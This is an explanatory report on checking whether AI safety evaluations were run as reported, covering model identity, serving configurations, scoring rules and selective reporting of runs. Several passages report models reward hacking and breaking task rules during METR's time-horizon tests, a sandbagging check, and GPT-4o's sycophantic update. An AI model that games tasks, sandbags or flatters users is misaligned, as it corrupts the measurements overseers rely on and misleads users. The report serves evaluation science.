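# Verifying That AI Safety Evaluations Were Run as Reported

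## What it means to verify that an evaluation was run as reported

A safety evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a weapon, or how it behaves, such as whether it refuses to help. Someone gives the model a series of questions or tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Companies use the scores when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. They also publish many of the scores, and governments, customers and researchers rely on them without having seen the tests.

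Most debate about evaluation results concerns whether the test was a good one. People pay less attention to the prior question of whether the test took place as described, and on the model that the public can use. An *evaluation run* is one execution of a test with a given model, inputs, settings and scoring method. An *execution check* is any procedure that confirms that a run took place as reported, regardless of how good the test is.

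### From a model to a score

A language model consists mainly of its *weights*, billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so many developers keep the weights secret.

Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a *checkpoint*. Checkpoints of the same model can behave differently, and testers who start before launch may receive an earlier checkpoint than the one released. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two recent language models, calls checkpoints "snapshots" and reports results from the final snapshots except where noted.

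A *hosted model* runs on computers that belong to its developer or to a cloud company. Users reach it through a chat page or an *API* (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. They cannot access the weights or see what else shapes the answer. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026), these other factors typically include system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's text), document retrieval, misuse filters, sampling settings, hardware and serving software. The weights and these other factors together make up the *configuration*.

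*Best Practice* (2026) describes the usual steps for producing an evaluation score. It is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The evaluator defines what to measure, picks the test items, and fixes a protocol for formatting the prompts, querying the model, and scoring the output. The evaluator then writes the code, does a small trial run to catch bugs, does the full run, and checks the logs for faults.

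The *harness* is the software that carries out the protocol. It feeds the test items to the model, gives the model any tools it may use, and records and scores the answers. Its design can affect the score. For example, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.5 did better on long tasks when the harness preserved the relevant context as the interaction grew.

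A *grader* scores each answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes three kinds: code (which might check whether the answer matches a given string), a second language model that applies written criteria, and a person. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, evaluators often run each item several times and average the scores. The harness then reduces all the records to one percentage, which may be the only part of the run that outsiders see.

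Developers do much of this testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house. Outside evaluators, who are not employed by the developer, also test some models. The results appear mostly in a *model card* or *system card*, the developer's own document describing a model and its test results, often released with the model. Some outside evaluators also publish full reports on their own websites. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, system cards often give "scant" detail about how developers reached their results. NIST, the American standards institute, writes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

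### One result, taken apart

Suppose a developer reports that "Model X refused 98% of 500 harmful requests." Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 System Card* reports a similar result for a real model, which gave a harmless response to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of requests that clearly broke the company's usage policy. The figure was 98.45% in the model's standard mode and 99.06% when it reasoned at length before answering. Anthropic ran these tests only in English and had replaced a small subset of the prompts since the previous model.

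For Model X, 98% means 490 refusals and ten answers. A reader who accepts the sentence accepts several separate facts along with it.

Verifying an evaluation includes checking which configuration of the model was tested. "Model X" could mean the bare model behind the API or the chat product with its system prompt and filters. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different names because their safeguards differ. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in its chat site's system prompt than through the API with no system prompt. A refusal rate measured on the API therefore shouldn't be reported as the chat product's rate, or vice versa.

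The 500 requests may be the whole test set or what remained after someone removed items. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post by a writer of OpenAI's critique of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, compares how companies ran that test. Anthropic evaluated one model on 489 of the 500 tasks, and OpenAI for a long time used a subset of 477. Both companies disclosed the smaller number, and there may be good reasons to drop a task. But Model X failed only ten times, so leaving out eleven requests that included those ten would raise its score to 100%.

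The *settings* include the amount of randomness in the model's word choice, how long it may reason, and how many attempts it gets. Changing them can have a large effect on results. OpenAI's playbook cites a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a tenfold increase in the model's token budget (the amount of text it could process and produce) improved performance by up to 59%.

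Verifying an evaluation includes checking which scoring rule was used, because two rules can score the same reply differently. Suppose Model X says "I'm sorry, I can't help" and then supplies half of the requested chemical recipe. A grader that searches for the words "I can't help" would record a refusal, but a chemist reading the reply would not.

Verifying a result includes checking whether other runs exist, because the 98% may come from the only run, the last of several, or the best of several. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to tag each log as a debugging run, a development run or a final test. Anyone with these records can tell which run produced the score, but readers of a model card normally don't have them.

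*Whether the public gets the same configuration.* Everything above concerns a past event, but a customer wants to know whether the system they will use has the configuration that was evaluated.

### Validity, execution and identity

These facts bear on three questions, and an evaluation can fail on any one of them while passing on the other two. Validity is whether the test measures the property it is said to measure, execution is whether the run happened as reported, and identity is whether the released model is the one that answered.

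A faithfully run test can still be a poor one. Suppose the developer of Model X collects 500 blunt requests, such as "tell me how to build a bomb", from a list that has been public for years. The team runs every one, keeps complete logs, grades the responses correctly and counts 490 refusals. An observer in the room could confirm each entry, but the result would still be weak evidence of how the model responds when a user wraps the request in a short story or splits it into innocent-looking steps. OpenAI's playbook describes a real case in which a properly recorded run gave a misleading score. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, tested GPT-5.4 and first estimated roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those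 successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. No execution check would have caught this, because the runs had taken place exactly as recorded.

A sound test can be reported without having been run. Suppose specialists write 500 varied requests, including disguised and multi-step ones, along with a careful scoring guide, and the developer publishes the method. The team runs out of time in launch week and puts the previous version of Model X's 98% score in the model card. Every expert who reads the method section rightly approves of it, but none of them can tell from it whether anyone ran the test.

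Identity can fail even when the test is sound and was run correctly. Suppose the specialists run their test in March and Model X refuses 98%. In April the developer loosens a filter that has been blocking nurses' questions about drug doses, but keeps the name "Model X". The 98% is still true of the system that was tested, but customers can no longer use that system. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore split any safety claim into the claim that some configuration showed the property and the claim that the name still refers to that configuration. Outsiders currently have little means of checking the second claim. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API and found that none published information that would let an outsider verify that the served model is the one in its safety documents.

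For ordinary software, a partial remedy is the *hash*, a short string computed from a file by a standard procedure. The same file always yields the same string, and in practice any change to the file yields a different one. If a security auditor cites the hash of a program, anyone with a copy can check whether it is the program the auditor examined. A developer could likewise publish a hash of Model X's weights without revealing them. This would specify which weights the 98% refers to, but it would not cover the filters or the system prompt, and a customer with only API access has no file to hash.

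### Replication, peer review and audit

An execution check differs from replication, which means running the test again. A replication's result, whether or not it matches the original, doesn't establish that the evaluation was run as reported. If a second team queries Model X and gets 91%, the original figure may be wrong, the second team's method may differ, or the system may have changed under the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that nobody can tell these explanations apart without a stable link between name and configuration. If the second team gets 98%, it has learned that the figure is about right for the system it queried, but not that the first run took place, since the developer could have guessed the figure.

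For many purposes, replicating an evaluation on the same configuration is more useful than proving that the first run occurred, because a replication supplies fresh evidence about the model. But outsiders often lack the private test items, and they rarely get the version of the model without safeguards that developers use to measure dangerous abilities. When outsiders cannot repeat the run, they have to rely on its description.

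Peer reviewers judge from a manuscript whether the method supports the conclusion, and they ordinarily take the reported data as given. A manuscript describing a sound test would therefore pass review even if nobody had run the test.

An audit of a company's safety practices examines the organisation, including who may approve a release, whether staff follow the written procedure, and how the company guards its model weights. A company with excellent procedures can still publish a wrong number. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses the term *confirmatory assessment* for outside work on how a developer performed its own tests and whether its conclusions are well supported. The term covers replication, reviews of method and reviews of the whole assessment, so a report that an outside party "confirmed" a result doesn't establish whether anyone compared the published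 number with the record of the run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) uses a separate term, *robustness assessment*, for work in which outsiders apply their own methods. Such work can cast doubt on a developer's claim without examining the developer's run.

### How a report comes to be false

Four causes can make the Model X sentence false, and they differ in who knows about the falsehood and in what would reveal it.

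Honest error is the most ordinary reason for a report to be wrong, and developers' own corrections show that mistakes reach publication. Anthropic amended its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after its release, changing "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" for one test. The score did not change, but anyone who had tried to repeat the test from the original text would have used the wrong setting. Anthropic also lowered the published score of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research, from 83.97% to 83.73%. An improved detection method had flagged three more answers that the model reached by unintended means, and the company marked them as incorrect without running the evaluation again. Both errors were small and openly corrected, but published corrections can only cover errors that somebody noticed.

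A report that was accurate when the developer wrote it can become false after a routine change to the system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found it unusually agreeable. The company traced the problem to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and reversed it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis note that the model kept the same label throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. Providers need not intend to deceive anyone when they make such changes, which they do for maintenance, capacity and often safety.

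With selective reporting, every published number comes from a genuine run, but the report misleads because of what the developer leaves out. Suppose Model X refuses each request with a probability of 97%, independently of the others. Scores from runs of 500 requests would then scatter around 97% with a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, and the best of ten runs would score about 98% on average. A developer who published only the best run would gain about a point without altering any results. Real models answer many requests the same way every time, so the gain would usually be smaller. Selective reporting can also happen without any intent to deceive. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* sketches a launch week in which a team plans ten trials, loses three to infrastructure faults and, with everyone waiting, reports an average over five, so someone must have chosen which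 five of the seven valid trials to count.

A checker who examines only how the published run was executed will find nothing wrong here. The checker also has to know how many runs there were. Preregistration helps because the evaluator documents the experiments and has them reviewed and approved before getting access to the model.

Fabrication means reporting a run that did not occur, or altering its output. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a risk whenever a client pays a provider for a computation that the client lacks the resources to repeat. The client then cannot tell a real metric from one that the provider invented, obtained by a shortcut, or computed with a different model or dataset. Readers of a model card, though not paying clients, are in much the same position.

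What counts as good evidence depends on which of these causes a checker is looking for. Complete logs kept by the developer are enough to find many honest errors, since the developer has no reason to doctor them. The same logs are weak evidence when the checker suspects fabrication, because someone who invents a score can also invent the log. Checking for fabrication calls for evidence outside the developer's control, such as an observer at the run, a cryptographic commitment that fixes the model and the test items before the test begins, or a statement signed by the hardware about the software it ran.

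## Whether the model tested is the model people use

Even if an observer watches the whole run, it is evidence only about the system that answered. Customers request Model X by name and may get a different system from the one the developer tested. Ristea and Mavroudis define when a result from the tested system can be applied to the system that later users reach under the same name.

### From a name to a system

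An *identifier*, *i*, is whatever people use to refer to a system, such as "Model X" or an API address. The *resolution*, *r*, is the rule that maps an identifier to a configuration, *s*, so *r*(*i*) = *s*. If the identifier maps to no configuration, perhaps because the developer has retired the model, then *r*(*i*) = ⊥. For Model X, the resolution is the developer's routing, which determines the weights, system prompt and filters that handle each request.

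Two people can type the same name and reach different configurations, depending on when and where they ask. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore add a *context*, *C*, which is a set of circumstances such as a time period, a region or a group of users. For each circumstance *c* in *C*, *r*(*i*; *c*) is the configuration that a request reaches. The name has *referential stability* over *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*, meaning that everyone who uses the name in that context reaches the same system.

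In the earlier example, where the developer loosened a filter in April, the name "Model X" is stable over March but not over the whole spring. If the developer also applies a stricter filter in Europe, the name isn't stable even for a single day, unless the context excludes Europe.

A claim about a system, such as "it refuses 98% of these requests", is *bound* for use in *C* if the name is stable over *C* and resolves to a system (*r*(*i*) ≠ ⊥). Otherwise it is *unbound*. The 98% claim is unbound for the spring as a whole, because a customer in May cannot get from the name to the system tested in March.

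The symbols also make the two halves of a safety claim precise. For Model X, the substantive half is that some configuration *s* took the test and refused 98% of the requests, and the referential half is that *r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*. A customer needs both halves to be true, and each requires different evidence. Even complete logs of the March run don't show what the developer served in May. Ristea and Mavroudis call referential stability "necessary but not sufficient" for substantive claims. This slightly overstates the point, since by their own account an unbound claim can be true of the system that took the test, but stability is necessary for using the claim later.

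Names of hosted models resemble two kinds of names in Git, a common system for tracking versions of code. A *branch* is a name that moves to the newest version by design, and OpenAI can likewise change which model "gpt-4o" refers to. A *tag* is supposed to stay in place, but programmers can move it. Similarly, OpenAI documents the dated snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" as fixed, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI to leave it in place. Neither model name works like a *commit hash*, which comes from the content itself and so can't be moved to different content.

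### Six model names over two months

One of OpenAI's APIs returns a short string called `system_fingerprint` with each answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, the string identifies the configuration that served the request, and developers should treat a change in it as a sign that the system has changed. If a dated model name always led to the same configuration, every request using that name should return the same fingerprint.

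Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests. They used a single US account, set the randomness to zero and fixed the seed (the number that starts the random choices). They collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each name.

| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest one |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
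| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

No model name came close to returning the same fingerprint every time. Since the requests never changed, the variation must have come from OpenAI's side. This is strong evidence that an evaluator can't use the fingerprint field to specify which system a claim is about.

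Ristea and Mavroudis also conclude that dated names don't lead to a consistent configuration. That is true if "configuration" includes every detail of the servers, but it doesn't mean the models behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what determines the fingerprint. It might change when OpenAI installs new serving software or sends a request to another group of machines, and neither would necessarily affect the answers much. The study counted fingerprints but doesn't report comparing the answers. It defines a name as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and a fingerprint isn't enough to determine whether a difference is material.

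The overlaps between names suggest that the dated snapshots may have changed less than the fingerprint counts imply. "gpt-4o" and "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" shared 121 fingerprints, 94% of those the dated name returned. This fits OpenAI's documentation, according to which the undated name pointed to the August snapshot. The other two gpt-4o snapshots shared no fingerprints with any other name. The fingerprint therefore seems to depend partly on the snapshot. Each snapshot's weights may have stayed fixed while the system running them changed, but the fingerprints alone can't confirm this.

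OpenAI has since deprecated the field, meaning developers should stop relying on it. Its newer Responses API doesn't return the field, so users of that API have even less information for checking which model they are using.

### Three known mismatches

In April 2025, the name GPT-4o referred to several systems within a week, because OpenAI released an overly agreeable update and then withdrew it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Someone asking the same question each time would have reached the old model on Wednesday, the new model on Saturday, the new model with a different system prompt early on Monday, and the old model again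 the next Wednesday.

Before launching the update, OpenAI tried it on a small number of users, so different people were getting different models at the same time. The company did not proactively announce the update. By its own count, it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's release the previous May.

This case directly concerned safety. OpenAI wrote that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that this could raise mental health concerns. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

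Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, also from April 2025, had this mismatch from the day of release. Meta published the model's weights for anyone to download, but its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Llama 4*, cited an LMArena rating of 1417 for a different model, an "experimental chat version". LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that Llama 4's answers on the site were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

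Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's response that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this version was customised to please human voters. LMArena then rated the public version. According to AI News, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

LMArena's visitors really did cast the votes behind the results that Interconnects called "fake", and a check of how the site ran its comparisons would have found nothing wrong. The word "experimental" appeared in both the announcement and the name on the leaderboard, and heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta didn't state plainly that the rating didn't belong to the downloadable model. Selective reporting may also have played a part. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants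 there in March alone, and that LMArena didn't require companies to release or name such variants. The rating reflects how much people liked the answers, so we can learn little about safety from this case.

In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes reasoning tests, evaluated the capability of a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1. The preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI released o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the same set of tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

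OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had tested. The released model was tuned for chat and products, could take images as input, and had less computation available for each answer. The preview's training had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Because the models differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say how much of the gap in scores each difference caused. The scores aren't quite comparable either. At the medium setting, the released model returned only 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing seven as wrong. At the high setting, it returned too few for a reliable score. ARC Prize handled the mismatch well. On 16 April, it added a note to its December post saying that the released version was not the one it had tested.

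### What system cards disclose about versions

Developers now often state which version they tested. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share weights, Anthropic promises that each section names the configuration tested. Anthropic tests Mythos 5.1 to measure the model's underlying abilities and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public gets. Outside testers received different iterations, some trained against harmful behaviour and some not.

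Anthropic writes in one passage that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" and in another that it has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable 5.1. So a reader who sees "Mythos 5.1" beside a score can't tell from the name whether any safeguards were on during the test.

Developers also infer results for one configuration from tests of another. In the card for the previous pair, Anthropic reports how well Mythos 5 resisted malicious attacks when it worked as an *agent* (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks), and applies the finding "by extension" to Fable 5. This inference is reasonable if Fable 5 differs only in having stronger safeguards, but it is not a test of Fable 5.

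Sometimes one result covers several versions of a model. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes that model's card on a check for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from four versions (two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a version without safety training) and had another model grade the transcripts. Pooling makes sense for a broad search for problems, but a low rate of sandbagging in the whole sample could hide a higher rate in the model people use. If each version had supplied a quarter of the transcripts, only 250 would have come from the final snapshot.

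OpenAI makes a similar judgement about which versions need their own tests. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card*, a summary of the company's document, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro separately only where it judged the Pro setting could materially affect the risks or the appropriate safeguards. OpenAI ran its evaluations offline except where noted, so the results mostly don't come from the live service.

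All this helps a reader who trusts the developer, but Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders have no published information for checking it against the model people use.

### Testing with the safeguards removed

Some of these differences are deliberate. When developers want to know whether a model can do something dangerous, they often test a version that won't refuse. They can switch off the filters and other protections around the model, which leaves its weights unchanged. Or they can use a *helpful-only* version, which has had little or no safety training and therefore has different weights.

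A refusal hides what the model can do. Suppose the developer asks Model X fifty questions about making a nerve agent and it refuses them all. The score is zero, but Model X may still be able to answer every question, and a user who found a *jailbreak* (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) could get those answers. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without any filters. Testing the model without safeguards measures what such people would gain. The result also stays useful for longer, because it still applies if the developer changes a filter but not the weights.

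Anthropic tested two versions of Claude Opus 5 on running a covert influence campaign. The helpful-only version fell well short of being able to run one on its own, and the fully trained version refused. The first result measures the model's ability and the second its behavior when asked, so it would be a mistake to report one as the other.

If testers try hard to get the unprotected, helpful-only version of a model to do something dangerous and it can't, the public version probably can't either, because safeguards are meant to restrict a model rather than teach it new abilities. This may not hold if the helpful-only version comes from an earlier point in training, or if the public product has tools that the tested version lacked.

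Bad results from a helpful-only model are weaker evidence about the released model than good results are. In the same kind of influence-campaign test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. Even a conclusive result wouldn't have established that Fable 5.1 would run such a campaign for a member of the public, because that depends on how well its safety training and filters work, which requires separate tests.

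Developers also measure refusals with some safeguards off, and readers can easily misread the results. In the Claude Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model, acting as an agent, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, so the public product should block at least as many malicious requests as the test suggests, but the test doesn't show how many more.

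Tests on a helpful-only version of a model make identity harder to check. Even if everyone has been honest, the hash of that version's weights will not match the hash of the released weights. A checker would instead need evidence of how the two versions are related, such as training records showing that they came from the same model and where they diverged.

### Four hard cases

Whether a changed system is still "the same model" depends on which claim someone wants to carry over to it. Ristea and Mavroudis allow for this by considering only configurations "relevant to some class of security claims". Four common changes affect Model X's 98% refusal rate differently.

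The model people use may be a quantized copy of the one tested, with each weight stored less precisely to save memory and computing costs. Quantization changes the weights slightly, so the hash no longer matches, but the text may look the same. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to tell the answers of four models from those of their quantized copies. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. Earlier researchers had reached about 98% with the same kind of classifier when the texts came from entirely different models.

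That is good evidence that quantization barely changes ordinary conversation, but the prompts came from a general chat dataset, not a collection of harmful requests. Cai and colleagues warn that quantization might inadvertently affect safety. The 98% is a sensible first guess for a quantized Model X, but rerunning the 500 requests on the quantized model would be a better basis for a published claim. The issue comes up often with open-weight models because other companies can host their own copies. A host could even send some requests to the full model and the rest to a quantized copy under the same name.

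A new system prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably, even though the weights and their hash stay the same. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It reports that updates to the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat site, largely dealt with this. Model X with a new system prompt should therefore count as a different system when the claim is about its refusal rate, but it could usually count as the same one when the claim is about whether it can solve a difficult chemistry problem.

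*A new filter.* If a filter can only block requests, and the developer makes it stricter so that it blocks everything it did before and more, the change can't lower the refusal rate on the 500 requests, so 98% remains a valid minimum. Loosening the filter could lower the rate. The developer may intend to let through only harmless questions, as Anthropic did when it adjusted Fable 5.1's safeguards to block fewer of them than Fable 5's had at launch, but only a new test can confirm that no harmful ones get through as well.

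A later checkpoint has different weights because of further training, and its behavior may change a lot or for the worse. GPT-4o's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI suspects that together they made the model sycophantic. A later checkpoint of Model X therefore needs a new evaluation run, even if the developer considers the update minor and keeps the name.

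### Sameness by hash and by behaviour

There are two rules for deciding such cases. Two systems count as the same under the first if their hashes match, and under the second if they behave alike to within a stated tolerance.

A matching hash shows that the files it covers are identical to those tested, and nobody has to guess which behaviours to test. But an outsider also needs assurance that those files are the ones used to answer requests, which is the purpose of serving a model from attested hardware. Another difficulty is that any change to the files, however small, changes the hash. If OpenAI's fingerprints had been hashes of the whole serving setup, "gpt-4.1" would have counted as 223 systems in two months. No evaluator could test them all, and most of the differences between them may not have mattered.

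Under the strictest behavioural rule, which Cai and colleagues use, two systems are the same if they have the same probability of giving each possible answer to every prompt that users might send. No finite number of prompts can confirm this, so a checker has to pick a test and say how large a difference is acceptable.

For Model X, the rule might be that the released version's refusal rate must be within one percentage point of the tested version's. Suppose a checker sends 500 new requests of the same kind to the released version and again measures a 98% refusal rate. Because both scores vary by chance, the difference between them has a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the released version could still be more than one point worse. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,500 requests for each version. Fewer would be enough if both versions answered the same requests,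 since they would probably agree on most of them.

A tolerance also covers only the behaviour that someone measured. The GPT-4o update did well in most of OpenAI's offline evaluations and in its trial with users, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the measurements looked good.

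Small changes can add up as well. If each update lowers Model X's refusal rate by 0.8 points, every version is within one point of the one before it, but after five updates the rate has fallen from 98% to 94%. Checkers can catch this drift by comparing each version with the one originally tested. Changes are harder to detect when a provider knows the questions and tunes a new version to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis call this a *concealed update*, and it limits what anyone can learn by statistical testing through a public API.

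The two rules work better together. A developer could publish separate hashes for Model X's weights, system prompt and filters, and state in advance which results depend on which parts. If the filter's hash changed in April, customers would know to ask for a new refusal test, and the developer could use the one-point tolerance to decide whether the 98% result was still valid. A test of the bare model's chemistry knowledge wouldn't need repeating.

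## Whether the inputs, settings and scoring were those reported

A model's score depends on how someone runs the test, even when the configuration is exactly the one that customers use. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an open-weight model from Meta. Different parties reported that it scored 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, because they used different harnesses. A model card could quote either score without saying anything false.

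### Seven choices in a run

The harness usually adds text to each test item, such as instructions, worked examples or a required answer format. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that small variations in prompts can change outputs substantially, and lists undisclosed prompts among the threats to a study. To show what the model received, the evaluator has to keep the complete text sent for each item. A template in an appendix may not match that text, because someone may have edited it between runs.

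Tools also matter, since a model that can run code or search the web may solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The evaluator needs a log of every call and reply as well as a list of the available tools. If the search tool returned an error each time, the model in effect had no search tool, but the list would still include it.

The token budget can change scores a great deal, as the UK institute's cybersecurity test showed. It is useful to have a record of how many tokens the model used on each item and why each attempt ended. A budget that cut off half the attempts probably lowered the score, but one the model never reached made no difference.

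Suppose a model has a 2% chance of answering any harmful request, and each attempt is independent. If the tester asks once, the expected refusal rate is 98%. If the tester asks ten times and counts a refusal only when all ten replies are refusals, the expected rate is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. More generally, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on one attempt succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A checker therefore needs a numbered record of every attempt and the rule for combining the results.

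Sampling settings include the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's output is. The harness can log the settings it requested, but on a hosted model only the provider can see whether its servers applied them. Batzner and colleagues add that the same weights can give different results through different providers or different versions of the serving software, so the record should include the provider and the software version.

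To account for exclusions, the evaluator needs a list of every planned item with either a result or a reason the result is missing. The reasons matter because the missing items may not be typical. If the harness crashes mostly on long tasks, dropping the crashed items makes the test easier.

The last choice is the grader. If the evaluator saves the raw answers and the grader's version and instructions, someone else can score the run again without access to the model. Anthropic did this with its own records when it marked three more BrowseComp answers as incorrect. If the grader is a hosted model, though, it may have changed by then while keeping the same name.

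### One set of runs, three results

One scoring rule can matter more than all the other settings. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, which is how long people need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the tasks' rules more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness, so the estimate depended on how METR counted the attempts that broke the rules.

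| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the attempts as failures makes sense because the model didn't do the work it was set, but the estimate may be too low because the model might have managed some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with a skill it didn't demonstrate. Discarding them, which seems neutral, left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

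The choice of rule also changes how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate would be more than twenty times that of Opus 4.6.

A reader who had only one of these figures could not work out the others. A simpler score, the share of tasks solved, shows why. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which it solves 40 within the rules, fails 20 and breaks the rules in 40. Its score is 40% if rule-breaking counts as failure, 67% if the evaluator discards those attempts (40 out of 60), and 80% if they count as successes. A second model that solves 40, fails 60 and never breaks a rule scores 40% under all three methods, so someone who sees only "40%" can't tell the two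 models apart.

Let *h* be the share of attempts that are honest successes and *c* the share that break the rules. The three scores are *h*, *h*/(1 − *c*) and *h* + *c*. If a reader knows only *h*, then *c* could be anything from 0 to 1 − *h*, so the third score could be anything from *h* to 100%. If the developer also doesn't state the scoring rule, the reader can't tell which of the three scores it reported.

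Publishing *c* would be enough for this simple score but not for a time horizon, which also depends on the tasks where the model broke the rules. To recompute METR's three estimates, a reader would need the outcome of every attempt at each task, with the rule-breaking attempts labeled. The transcripts would also help, because the labels cover only the rule-breaking that METR detected, and an undetected case counts as an ordinary success in all three estimates.

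Reporting a confidence interval does not replace reporting the rule, because the interval covers only the statistical uncertainty under one rule and leaves out the uncertainty about which rule is right. The interval can therefore mislead a reader, who might reasonably take "11.3 hours, 95% interval 5 to 40" to mean that 71 hours was unlikely and 270 out of the question.

METR handled this well by publishing all three estimates and explaining why it trusted none of them. Its overall judgement was that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared. In November METR released an updated suite with much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks make it easier to measure long time horizons, but evaluators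 still have to decide how to count attempts that break the rules.

### Choosing among runs

METR's three estimates came from a single set of runs. A developer can also run a test several times and publish only one of the scores. If the test measures dangerous skills, the lowest score suits the developer best.

Suppose Model X has a 20% chance of solving each of 100 dangerous tasks, independently of the others, and the developer has promised extra safeguards if it scores 15% or more. The score from one run will vary around 20% with a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or 4 percentage points. A single run has about an 8% chance of scoring below 15%. The chance that at least one of ten runs does so is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and the lowest of the ten scores will average about 14%. The developer could then truthfully report a run in which the model stayed below the threshold.

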